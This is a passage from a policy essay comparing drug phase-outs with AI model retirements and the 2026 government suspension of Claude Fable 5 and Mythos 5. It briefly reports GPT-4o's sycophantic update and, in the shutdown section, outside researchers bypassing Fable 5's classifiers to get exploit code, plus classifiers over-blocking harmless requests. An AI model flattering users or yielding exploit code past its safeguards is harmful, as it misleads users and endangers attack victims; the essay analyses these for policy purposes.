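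Their first estimate was 295 fewer suicides in 2005–07. The Office for National Statistics later found problems in its coding of painkiller deaths, and Hawton's *Erratum* (2011) lowers the figure to 226, or 48 per cent fewer than expected. With accidental poisonings the total is 268. (All these suicide figures include open verdicts, where a coroner could not establish intent, and leave out deaths involving several drugs.)

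In *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales*, Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2012) used three more years of data to estimate that 13 people a quarter killed themselves with the drug from 2005 to 2010, compared with the 34 predicted from the earlier trend. That makes about 500 fewer suicides with the drug over 24 quarters. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the quarterly fall is 8 to 34, which gives a total of between about 190 and 820. Comparing 2005–10 with the average for 1998–2004 would have given about 1,060, twice the estimate.

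Most patients evidently switched to other painkillers. Prescriptions for co-codamol, which combines paracetamol and codeine, ended up 23 per cent above trend, tramadol 19 per cent and paracetamol 16 per cent. Suicides with co-proxamol fell by 21 a quarter, while those with other painkillers rose by an estimated 4, an increase that could easily have been due to chance. This fits the pharmacology, since most of the substitutes are less toxic in overdose.

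The studies can't show whether some people used a different method. Total suicides did not fall, and Hawton and colleagues suggest the 2008 recession may be why. But there were more than 1,100 suicides a quarter, with an uncertainty of about 90 either way, so the data could not have revealed a drop of 21 even if every one of those people had lived. Two of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they had given evidence to the committee that reviewed the drug, though the death counts came from official records.

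### Deaths during the phase-out

Critics of phase-outs object that the authorities knowingly let people go on being harmed. In Britain they did, and Hawton and colleagues give the number of deaths from co-proxamol alone, or co-proxamol with alcohol, for each year:

| Year | Stage | Suicides and open verdicts | Including accidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Before the announcement | 189 | 230 |
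| 2005 | Phase-out | 131 | 157 |
| 2006 | Phase-out | 67 | 81 |
| 2007 | Phase-out | 52 | 61 |
| 2008 | Withdrawn | 29 | 34 |
| 2009 | Withdrawn | 21 | 26 |
| 2010 | Withdrawn | 8 | 10 |

So 299 people died during the phase-out, slightly more than the 268 whose deaths it seems to have prevented over the same three years.

Immediate withdrawal would not have saved all of them, because people keep tablets at home. Ireland gives some idea of how many it might have saved. It withdrew the same drug, sold there as Distalgesic, in a single step in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* (Paul Corcoran and colleagues, 2010) reports what followed. Sales to pharmacies fell from 40 million tablets in 2005 to 500,000 in 2006. Compared with the three years before withdrawal, hospital cases of deliberate overdose with the drug were 72 per cent lower in the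 first year after it, 84 per cent lower in the second and 94 per cent lower in the third.

England and Wales took until the third year of their phase-out to achieve the reduction in deaths that Ireland achieved in its first year. If deaths in England and Wales had fallen as they did in Ireland, from the 2002–04 average of 232 a year, about 116 people would have died in 2005–07 instead of 299. By this estimate, the phase-out led to roughly 180 additional deaths.

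This figure is rough because the Irish study counted people who reached hospital, and most people who die of a co-proxamol overdose die before they get there. Ireland also saw more switching, with overdoses of similar prescription painkillers rising by 44 per cent, although that increase was only a fifth as large as the fall in Distalgesic overdoses. Still, the harm would be small only if the pattern in Britain were very different.

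The phase-out gave people in chronic pain time to find something else that worked, which might justify those deaths. Hawton and colleagues did not measure pain in either study, so nobody can weigh that benefit against the deaths. Their prescribing data suggest that three years was too long for most patients. Prescriptions dropped steeply in the first six months, which means that many people changed drugs soon after the announcement. A one-year phase-out, with an exception for the hardest cases, might have kept most of the benefit with fewer deaths.

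The rule against new patients probably greatly limited the damage. It stopped the group at risk from growing, while patients who relied on the drug could keep taking it. A developer could likewise close a model to new users on the day it announces the end date, which is easy with a hosted model because users have to log in.

### Cisapride

Cisapride (Propulsid), made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, treated severe night-time heartburn. It could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, mostly in patients who had certain other illnesses or took drugs that interacted with it, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. The FDA tried warnings first. In June 1998 it added to the boxed warning, and Janssen wrote to doctors listing the patients who should not take the drug.

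In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2000, Walter Smalley and colleagues compared cisapride use in the year before the warning with use in the year after it at two managed-care organisations and a state Medicaid programme. The share of users with a listed reason to avoid the drug fell from 26 to 24 per cent at the first site, from 30 to 28 per cent at the second, and from 60 to 58 per cent at the third.

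*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (2000) reports a better result in another managed-care population. After the same warning, overlapping prescriptions for cisapride and a drug that interacted with it fell by 30 per cent, though most of these dangerous combinations remained. Both findings could be right, because Smalley's team counted illnesses as well as drugs, and a pharmacist's computer can flag a dangerous pair of prescriptions but may have no record of the patient's heart disease.

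By the end of 1999 the FDA (2000) had linked cisapride to 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythm, 80 of them fatal. On 23 March 2000 Janssen announced that it would stop selling the drug on 14 July. According to the FDA's *Janssen Pharmaceutica Stops Marketing Cisapride in the US* (2000), the delay would give patients and doctors "adequate time" to choose another treatment. Janssen (2000) told doctors in an April letter that pharmacies would have stock until about mid-August.

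A limited-access programme would also run from 1 May for patients whom nothing else had helped. To enter, a patient had to have tried all the standard treatments and passed laboratory tests and an electrocardiogram, which the doctor would repeat at set intervals. A gastroenterologist had to be involved in the patient's care.

The Health Research Group, which had petitioned against phenformin in 1977, wanted cisapride off the shelves within two weeks. In Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)* (2000), it told the FDA that 23 more deaths had been reported between 1 January and 28 March. At that rate, nearly 40 more would be reported between the announcement and mid-August. The real number may have been lower, since doctors were already moving patients off the drug, or higher, since they fail to report most drug reactions. A report also doesn't prove that cisapride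 caused the death.

Public Citizen wrongly cited phenformin as a drug that the government had removed immediately. The Secretary allowed 90 days, not much less than the 113 days between Janssen's announcement and the end of cisapride sales. The group had a stronger complaint about how long general sales would continue while the restricted programme was being set up. Once that programme opened on 1 May, patients with no alternative could get the drug through it. Ordinary heartburn patients needed cisapride least, because they could take antacids or any of several other drugs, yet they could still buy it for three and a half months.

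### Makena

The FDA refused a phase-out when it withdrew Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. It had approved Makena in 2011 under its accelerated procedure, based on a trial in 463 women, and required a larger trial to confirm that babies benefited. That trial, in 1,708 women, found no benefit. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that 11.0 per cent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent on placebo. In the Makena group, 5.4 per cent of babies died or had serious complications, compared with 5.2 per cent in the placebo group.

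The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, and the maker asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The FDA's advisers then voted 14 to 1 for removal. Covis, which by then owned the drug, offered to withdraw it voluntarily if it could have a wind-down period. According to the company's statement, carried by Medthority, patients would finish their 21-week course and Covis would use up its remaining stock.

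The FDA's drug centre refused. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Makena Saga Shows How Hard it is to Remove Unproven Drug* (2023) recounts that the centre had found no evidence that stopping Makena harmed anyone. Further injections, however, carried further risk, including blood clots and allergic reactions (FDA, 2024).

On 6 April 2023 the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, and its chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, withdrew the approval with immediate effect. According to BioPharma Dive, they reasoned that keeping the drug on sale could not be justified unless its benefits outweighed its risks, "even where there is an unmet need". The drug centre could still let patients finish treatment, and the FDA acknowledged that some stock had already been distributed.

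Their reasoning seems right. A phase-out protects people from the effects of losing a product's benefits, and judging by the trial, a woman who missed her last ten injections lost none. The strongest objection is that she might not have believed this and might have turned to a version mixed by a pharmacy, as Covis warned.

The refusal may not have shortened sales by much, though. Covis made its offer soon after the hearing in October 2022. If the drug centre had accepted at the start of November and barred new patients, the last 21-week course would have ended in late March 2023, before the final decision came. Daniel Aaron, a lawyer and doctor whom Craven interviewed, thought the offer was probably "just an extension of sales". He may be right, but the slow procedure extended sales for much longer. By the time of the final decision, Makena had stayed on the market for two and a half years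 after the FDA first proposed to remove it.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI has taken some version of GPT-4o away from ChatGPT users three times, twice without notice and once with 15 days' notice.

The first removal was the rollback of an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made GPT‑4o more sycophantic, and three days later OpenAI began to restore the earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its training, which had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. A phase-out would have served no purpose, because the replacement was the model everyone had been using the week before, and few people could have come to depend on the new one.

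The second removal went badly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it took GPT-4o and several other models out of ChatGPT the same day. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose working routines had broken and others who felt bereft. By 10 August Sam Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and he called suddenly removing models that people relied on for work "a mistake". Only paying subscribers got it back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Most former users therefore still had no access, but new users could get the model by paying, whereas the British rule on co-proxamol excluded new patients.

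Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on business, enterprise and education plans could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular task. These customers had 64 days' notice, compared with 15 for individual subscribers.

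The retirement did not affect access through the API, the programming interface that lets other companies' software call the model. A user with some technical skill, or with an app built on the API, could still talk to GPT-4o after 13 February, and OpenAI promised advance notice before ending that access. For anyone who thinks the model was dangerous, the withdrawal was only partial.

OpenAI's instructions were not always clear about who still had access. Its help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes GPT-4o as retired in one paragraph and lists it as available a few lines later, so customers can't plan around the end date.

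GPT-4o stayed available to subscribers for six months after its return in August, which is longer than either cisapride or phenformin got. But users knew the end date for only the last 15 days, so someone who wanted to move a long writing project to another model had no particular reason to start in October.

### What the 0.1 per cent figure shows

OpenAI justified the timing partly by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. It did not say whether this was a share of all users or only of subscribers. It would be 800,000 people out of all 800 million weekly users, or 40,000 out of subscribers alone if one user in 20 paid.

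If the first reading is right, the figure also understates the model's popularity, because most users could not choose it. If one in 20 users had access, 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who had the option. A daily count also misses people who used the model once or twice a week.

The figure does show that most people had moved on, or had never cared which model they were using, so more notice would have done little for them. It can't show how hard the change would be for the rest. During a phase-out, people who find it easy to switch leave first, so those who remain are increasingly the ones who find it hard. One would expect a share of 0.1 per cent if the transition had gone well, but also if only the most dependent users were left. To tell which was the case, OpenAI would have had to look at how those people used the model, for example how many hours a day they spent with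 it and whether they had tried the newer models and come back.

OpenAI also justified retiring GPT-4o by saying it had built what people liked about the model into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It then retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o. Anyone who had settled on GPT-5.1 as the closest substitute had to move again within a month. When doctors take a patient off a drug, they try to avoid a second switch like this by picking a replacement the patient can stay on.

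### How much notice developers give

AI companies have mostly written their notice rules for businesses that use their APIs, not for people who chat with the models. In late 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Google promised as little as two weeks for preview versions of its Gemini models, though its finished versions last longer. OpenAI sets a date for each model. In November 2025, it gave developers about three months to stop using chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version closest to the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT subscribers later got 15 days' notice.

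The difference is understandable because a business may have to rewrite and retest its software, while a person can just type into a different model. But this reasoning holds only if the main burden of losing a model is technical work. About 200 people attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco in August 2025, after Anthropic had shut off models in that family with two months' notice, according to Platformer. Some of the mourners were plainly enjoying themselves, but the funeral suggests that some people saw the model as more than a tool.

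In November 2025 Anthropic went further than a notice period and committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, barring extreme cases. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, without promising to act on them. It kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after formally retiring it in January 2026.

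Keeping the weights means that a mistaken withdrawal stays reversible, but it doesn't help a user on the day the model goes.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, proposed a stricter rule after the GPT-5 launch. He said developers should give people at least several months to switch models and look for ways to keep old models running longer. His one exception was for a risk of catastrophic harm. The three months' notice for chatgpt-4o-latest may meet his standard, but none of the other notice periods above clearly does.

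Newton's rule works well for the case he had in mind. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 to simplify its product, and in January 2026 it gave low usage and better successors as its reasons for retiring it. When a company retires a model for reasons like these, a longer phase-out takes server time and engineers' attention, which the company can reasonably give for its customers' sake.

The exception is too narrow for models that are dangerous in more ordinary ways. Co-proxamol killed more than 200 people a year in England and Wales, and cisapride was linked to 80 deaths in six and a half years. AI researchers usually use "catastrophe" to mean something closer to a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, so neither drug would count. Read literally, Newton's rule would keep a model running for several more months even if it contributed to a few suicides a month. A better exception would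 cover any serious harm that is likely during the notice period and that the developer can't prevent by other means.

### Character.AI's stepped reduction

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, took an approach closer to tapering a drug. On 29 October 2025, facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and questions from regulators, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. It also began building other features for them, such as interactive stories.

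A falling limit answers part of the objection to phase-outs. If the limit had dropped evenly from two hours a day to zero over the 27 days, a teenager could have chatted for at most 27 hours, half of what a constant two-hour limit would have allowed. The reduction would have fallen on the heaviest users, who are presumably the most attached and exposed. Someone who chatted for 20 minutes a day would hardly have noticed until the last week.

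But 20 minutes is long enough for a dangerous conversation. A time limit suits harms that build up with use, such as dependence or a slowly deepening delusion, but does much less to stop a chatbot from giving a suicidal teenager bad advice on a single evening. The company would have needed better crisis safeguards for that, whatever the limit. It is also unclear whether the taper made losing access any easier, because nobody seems to have published a comparison with teenagers who lost it all at once.

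## The case against withdrawal on thin evidence

People who want a product withdrawn immediately and people who prefer a phase-out both believe the product does serious harm, but governments sometimes act before anyone has established that. Critics of such withdrawals argue that many early alarms turn out to be minor, and that a mistaken removal hurts every user who benefited from the product. They also distrust the power itself, because an official who doesn't have to explain a removal could order one for bad reasons. They want the government to show its evidence and try milder measures before a shutdown.

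Opponents of withdrawal on thin evidence use the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as their main AI example. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had forced a generally available model offline before.

### The shutdown and the return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

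Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

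On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, and by about 10 pm both models were offline worldwide.

The letter did not mention American users. But US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered a French student in Boston as well as a user in Paris, along with Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the only sure way to exclude foreigners was to exclude everyone. Officials probably did not object, since by their own account they had spent part of that day asking Anthropic to pull Fable 5.

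Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies on it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

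Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found over 99 per cent of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra refusals, so outsiders can't tell how much the change affected ordinary programmers.

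### The government's best case

The government could start from Anthropic's own repeated warnings that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Senator Mark Warner said he had heard from the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". Tom's Hardware reported a later clarification that this happened in an authorised internal test, in which Mythos worked alongside other tools. Even so, such a model could do great damage in the wrong hands. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind a set of safeguards, so if those failed completely, the public would have access to everything Mythos can do.

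Officials could not have known on 12 June how complete the bypass was. A successful attack on a bank or a power grid is hard to undo, while a developer can switch a hosted model back on. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few people can have depended on it yet, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Given all this, even a small chance of a complete bypass could justify a short suspension.

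That reasoning also limits how long the suspension should last. Suppose officials first estimate a 1 in 20 chance of a complete bypass, and tests over the following days lower that estimate to 1 in 1,000. The case for keeping the model offline would then be fifty times weaker than on the first evening.

The administration also says it tried a milder step first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". On this account, Anthropic would not take a warning seriously, much as Warner-Lambert kept selling troglitazone in the US after the drug's withdrawal in Britain.

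The bypass doesn't explain the whole order, though, because it concerned Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5 had far fewer to get past. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls some weeks earlier, when it learned of a foreign organisation that had access to Mythos and, it said, direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan add, citing The Washington Post, that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. A ban on foreign access makes more sense as a response to worries about Chinese access than to a faulty classifier.

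### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic argued that the bypass had given nobody any new ability. It tested weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could write the one piece of exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If that is right, any ability attackers lost when Fable 5 was taken offline was still available elsewhere.

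Anthropic's second argument was about precedent. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would, as a general standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The premise is sound, because nobody knows how to build a model that resists every bypass. If 100 outside teams attack a model and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding some narrow weakness, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. A rule that required a recall for any weakness would remove every model that attracts enough attention.

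But officials described a narrower rule. One told Axios that they did not see other models as national-security threats, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 could stay on sale despite having the same weakness. Anthropic's prediction was therefore too broad in June 2026, although it becomes more plausible as more developers reach the level of Mythos.

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it produced, which seems to have been little, while the government worried about what the model could do if someone got past every safeguard. A partial bypass is some evidence about that risk, much as a raised liver enzyme in a patient on troglitazone was a reason to look harder even though it was not liver failure. The strength of that evidence depends on how the safeguards work. Anthropic says the technique only reached its margin for error, where the classifiers block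 requests that are probably harmless, and that no one had found a "universal" bypass that unlocks a wide range of attacks. A gap in that margin is only weak evidence that the classifiers would also fail to block more dangerous requests.

Much of this rests on one party's word:

| Claim | Who makes it | What others say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker models could do all that the bypass drew out of Fable 5 | Anthropic, from its own tests | Several outside security experts agree; the government has published no test |
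| Government testers judged the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic | The order implies that other officials disagreed about the old ones |
| Officials spent hours early on 12 June asking Anthropic to pull Fable 5 | An official | A source at Anthropic describes a call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and no details |
| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass | Sacks | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
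| The government explicitly approved Fable 5's release | Anthropic | A source close to the company earlier said only that the government had not objected |
| An organisation with Mythos access had ties to the Chinese Communist Party | The White House | A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a global telecoms firm without any threat |

Amazon's report would settle some of these points. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy Anthropic gave her and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. She is a respected specialist, but Anthropic chose her to read it. Anthropic has the stronger technical case on the published evidence, partly because the government has published very little.

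### The security professionals' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the White House to reverse the order. The letter had over 40 signatories on the evening of 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and about 100 on 15 June (The Next Web, *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*). On 16 June, Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 and Axios counted nearly 150 (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories Fortune counted included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former AI officer at the NSA.

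The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw and proving it is real. An attacker then builds on the proof, while a defender uses it to write and test a fix. Stamos said that Fable 5 could produce such proofs, but that only the Mythos models could turn them into complete automated attacks. Security teams that lose the tool fix flaws more slowly, but criminals can switch to other models, including Chinese ones that no US order reaches.

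The letter also says that other models can do what alarmed the government, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that defenders suffered a serious loss. If GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws, defenders could use it too. Both claims can be true only if the banned models had further abilities that defenders were using and attackers could not access. Mythos 5 fits that description because only approved organisations had it, but Fable 5 hardly does, since its safeguards blocked so much security work that the letter calls them a "source of humor".

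So most of the loss to defenders probably came from Mythos 5, which the government restored first. Defense One (2026) reported that the order could disrupt some of the NSA's work with that model. Nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired during those two weeks, or any attacks that the order prevented. The signatories reasonably inferred from who had access to what that defenders lost more than attackers. They have less support for their claim that there was no "real risk" to justify the order, since few of them can have read Amazon's report.

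### The legal objections

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had not previously used one to cut off every foreigner in the world.

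Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the ban, because the ban also covered Canadians.

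It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as receiving an export, since the model's weights never leave the server. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

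The government could reply that a model's answer might count as technology under the rules, which define the term to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework "facially plausible" for this reason. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help to build. The government might also argue that a foreign laboratory could question the model millions of times and train a copy on the replies. But the deemed-export rules exclude compiled software, even though an expert can, with much work, recover the source code from it.

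No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A suspension of a few weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a government from imposing short suspensions.

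Even people who think the order was lawful can object to how the government made it. It did not publish the letter, which became public on 16 June only because Bloomberg obtained it. According to Gizmodo, the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic had no published standard showing what had triggered the order or what would end it, and it had to negotiate instead of appealing. In the phenformin case, Judge Corcoran could check the Secretary's reasoning against estimates of deaths, five stated criteria and a public hearing, while a judge reviewing Lutnick's letter would have had very little to check.

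The secrecy also makes it harder to rule out a bad motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. This doesn't show that the Commerce Department was retaliating, and a White House official denied any connection, but a published finding would have addressed the suspicion better than the denial. The Washington Post reported that members of the House asked the department what analysis it had done and what "principled distinctions" it drew between models.

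### An "FDA for AI"

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a pre-release security review for AI models, which he compared to FDA drug approval. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June instead set up a voluntary scheme and disclaimed any licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence on Anthropic. A reader commenting on Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* described the result as "the recall power with none of the approval half".

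The phrase is roughly right, though the government already knew something about the model. Anthropic says that US officials helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the government had made no formal, reasoned decision that the model was safe enough. The FDA makes such a decision when it approves a drug, so if doctors later report liver failure in patients, it can check the approval file to see what risk it has already accepted. There was no agreed level of risk to compare with the bypass that Amazon reported.

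Supporters of a statutory process want to fill that gap, though they differ on how. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and Amodei called for mandatory outside testing two days before the order. Sacks has accused the company of using fear to win regulation that suits it, and a rich developer can indeed afford an approval process better than a small one can. Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine the details of its proposal closely, but it doesn't make a secret letter the better procedure.

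The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, examined the comparison in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The report finds that the FDA is most powerful before a product goes on sale, when a company needs its permission, and that its ability to act drops sharply afterwards. The institute favours stronger checks before release but takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency. It also thinks FDA-style testing suits particular uses, such as software for screening job applicants, better than general-purpose models, because no one can list in advance all the harms they might cause.

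Opponents of licensing also objected to the June procedure. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers FDA-style approval slow and open to political abuse, but judges the June procedure worse because a formal agency has to give public reasons tied to specific risks and allow an appeal. He argues that companies that skip a supposedly voluntary review can now expect retaliation through whatever legal tool is available. His description does not fully fit Anthropic, which says it had cooperated with government testing before the launch.

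A licensing system would still need a rule for deciding which discoveries after approval justify a withdrawal. Rofecoxib, troglitazone and cisapride all passed the FDA's review, and Anthropic expected people to find bypasses after release no matter how carefully it tested.

Two proposals try to supply one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* calls for public criteria, a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before a suspension, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and an end to the suspension after 30 days unless new evidence supports renewal. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants a new agency that could review an urgent claim within 72 hours and impose a proportionate, temporary measure. A narrow bypass might require a repair and closer monitoring, while only an acute threat might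 require an emergency order. The burden of proof would stay with the government, the reverse of what supporters of immediate removal want.

The 30-day limit would not have affected Fable 5, which was back after 19 days, but a 72-hour review might have. Anthropic had already compared Fable 5 with other public models by the evening of 12 June, so a competent agency could probably have repeated the comparison by 15 June. But CAISI has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser, and it would have to keep experts on call for alarms that may be rare.

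The Atlantic Council's requirement of ongoing harm also seems too strict. It would bar a suspension when testers had found a complete bypass but criminals had not yet used it, which is when a suspension would do the most good. A substantial likelihood of serious harm, the test that Corcoran accepted for phenformin, would be a better threshold.

### Where the drug comparison fails

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can identify the product and see what testing the company does, the likely harms are known and measurable, and unapproved products are hard to sell. The paper argues that advanced AI models meet these conditions poorly, though this could change. Withdrawal depends on some of the same conditions, but the differences between drugs and AI models affect it in other ways.

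A dangerous drug has to leave the market or stay with a warning because a chemist can't alter a molecule that patients are already taking, but a developer can repair a model, sometimes within days. The decision then depends on the harm expected before the repair is ready, which usually makes a full withdrawal harder to justify. Someone still has to check the repair, because troglitazone showed that a safeguard that looks good on paper can fail in use. Anthropic's 99 per cent is its own figure for one technique and doesn't show how the new classifier would do against the next one.

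Anthropic could technically have switched Fable 5 back on in minutes, but getting permission took 18 days. Being able to restore a model quickly limits the harm of a mistaken suspension only if someone has a duty to review the suspension quickly. US drug law creates that duty by requiring a hearing after an emergency suspension. The same requirement would work well for AI models, but the government left it out in June.

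Warnings and informed consent can protect a patient, but not the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model. The benefit of a withdrawal still depends on what users turn to instead. Removing co-proxamol seems to have saved lives because most of the alternatives were less deadly. Removing a model protects victims only to the extent that the attacker's next choice is less useful for attacks, so Anthropic's tests of weaker models were relevant even though Anthropic ran them.

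No one can run a placebo-controlled trial of whether a model increases cyberattacks, but testers can give several models identical tasks in an afternoon, far faster than any drug company can compare painkillers. The weaker models served as a control group. VIGOR showed how much depends on the choice of control, and that the company with the most at stake may favour the interpretation that suits it. An independent body should therefore choose the comparison models and repeat the tests, including with skilled people trying to push the bypass further than Amazon did.

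A rofecoxib tablet contained 25 mg or 50 mg, and experts still argued over whether harm at the higher dose applied to the lower. An AI model has no fixed dose, and it can change after release. Fable 5 in July differed slightly from the June version because it had a new classifier. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes make it hard to say what a regulator has approved, or to pool evidence from different versions. A withdrawal order should name the version and settings that the evidence concerns. On the published evidence, a finding about Fable 5's classifiers gave no reason to take Mythos 5 away from an American power company.

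Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can contain the spread of an open-weight model after its release. Drug withdrawals therefore offer almost no lessons for these models beyond the case for testing before release. A government that relies on shutdowns will also tend to act against developers that kept control of their weights, because those are the ones it can reach. If it does so on weak evidence, it gives other developers a reason to publish their weights.

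## The case for restricting access instead of removing the product

Phenformin and cisapride stayed available to a few patients after general sales ended, and Mythos 5 became available again to a list of approved organisations before the government lifted its order. In those cases, restricted access reduced the effects of removal. Some patients, doctors and AI developers want restricted access to replace removal when a small group of users gets most of a product's benefit.

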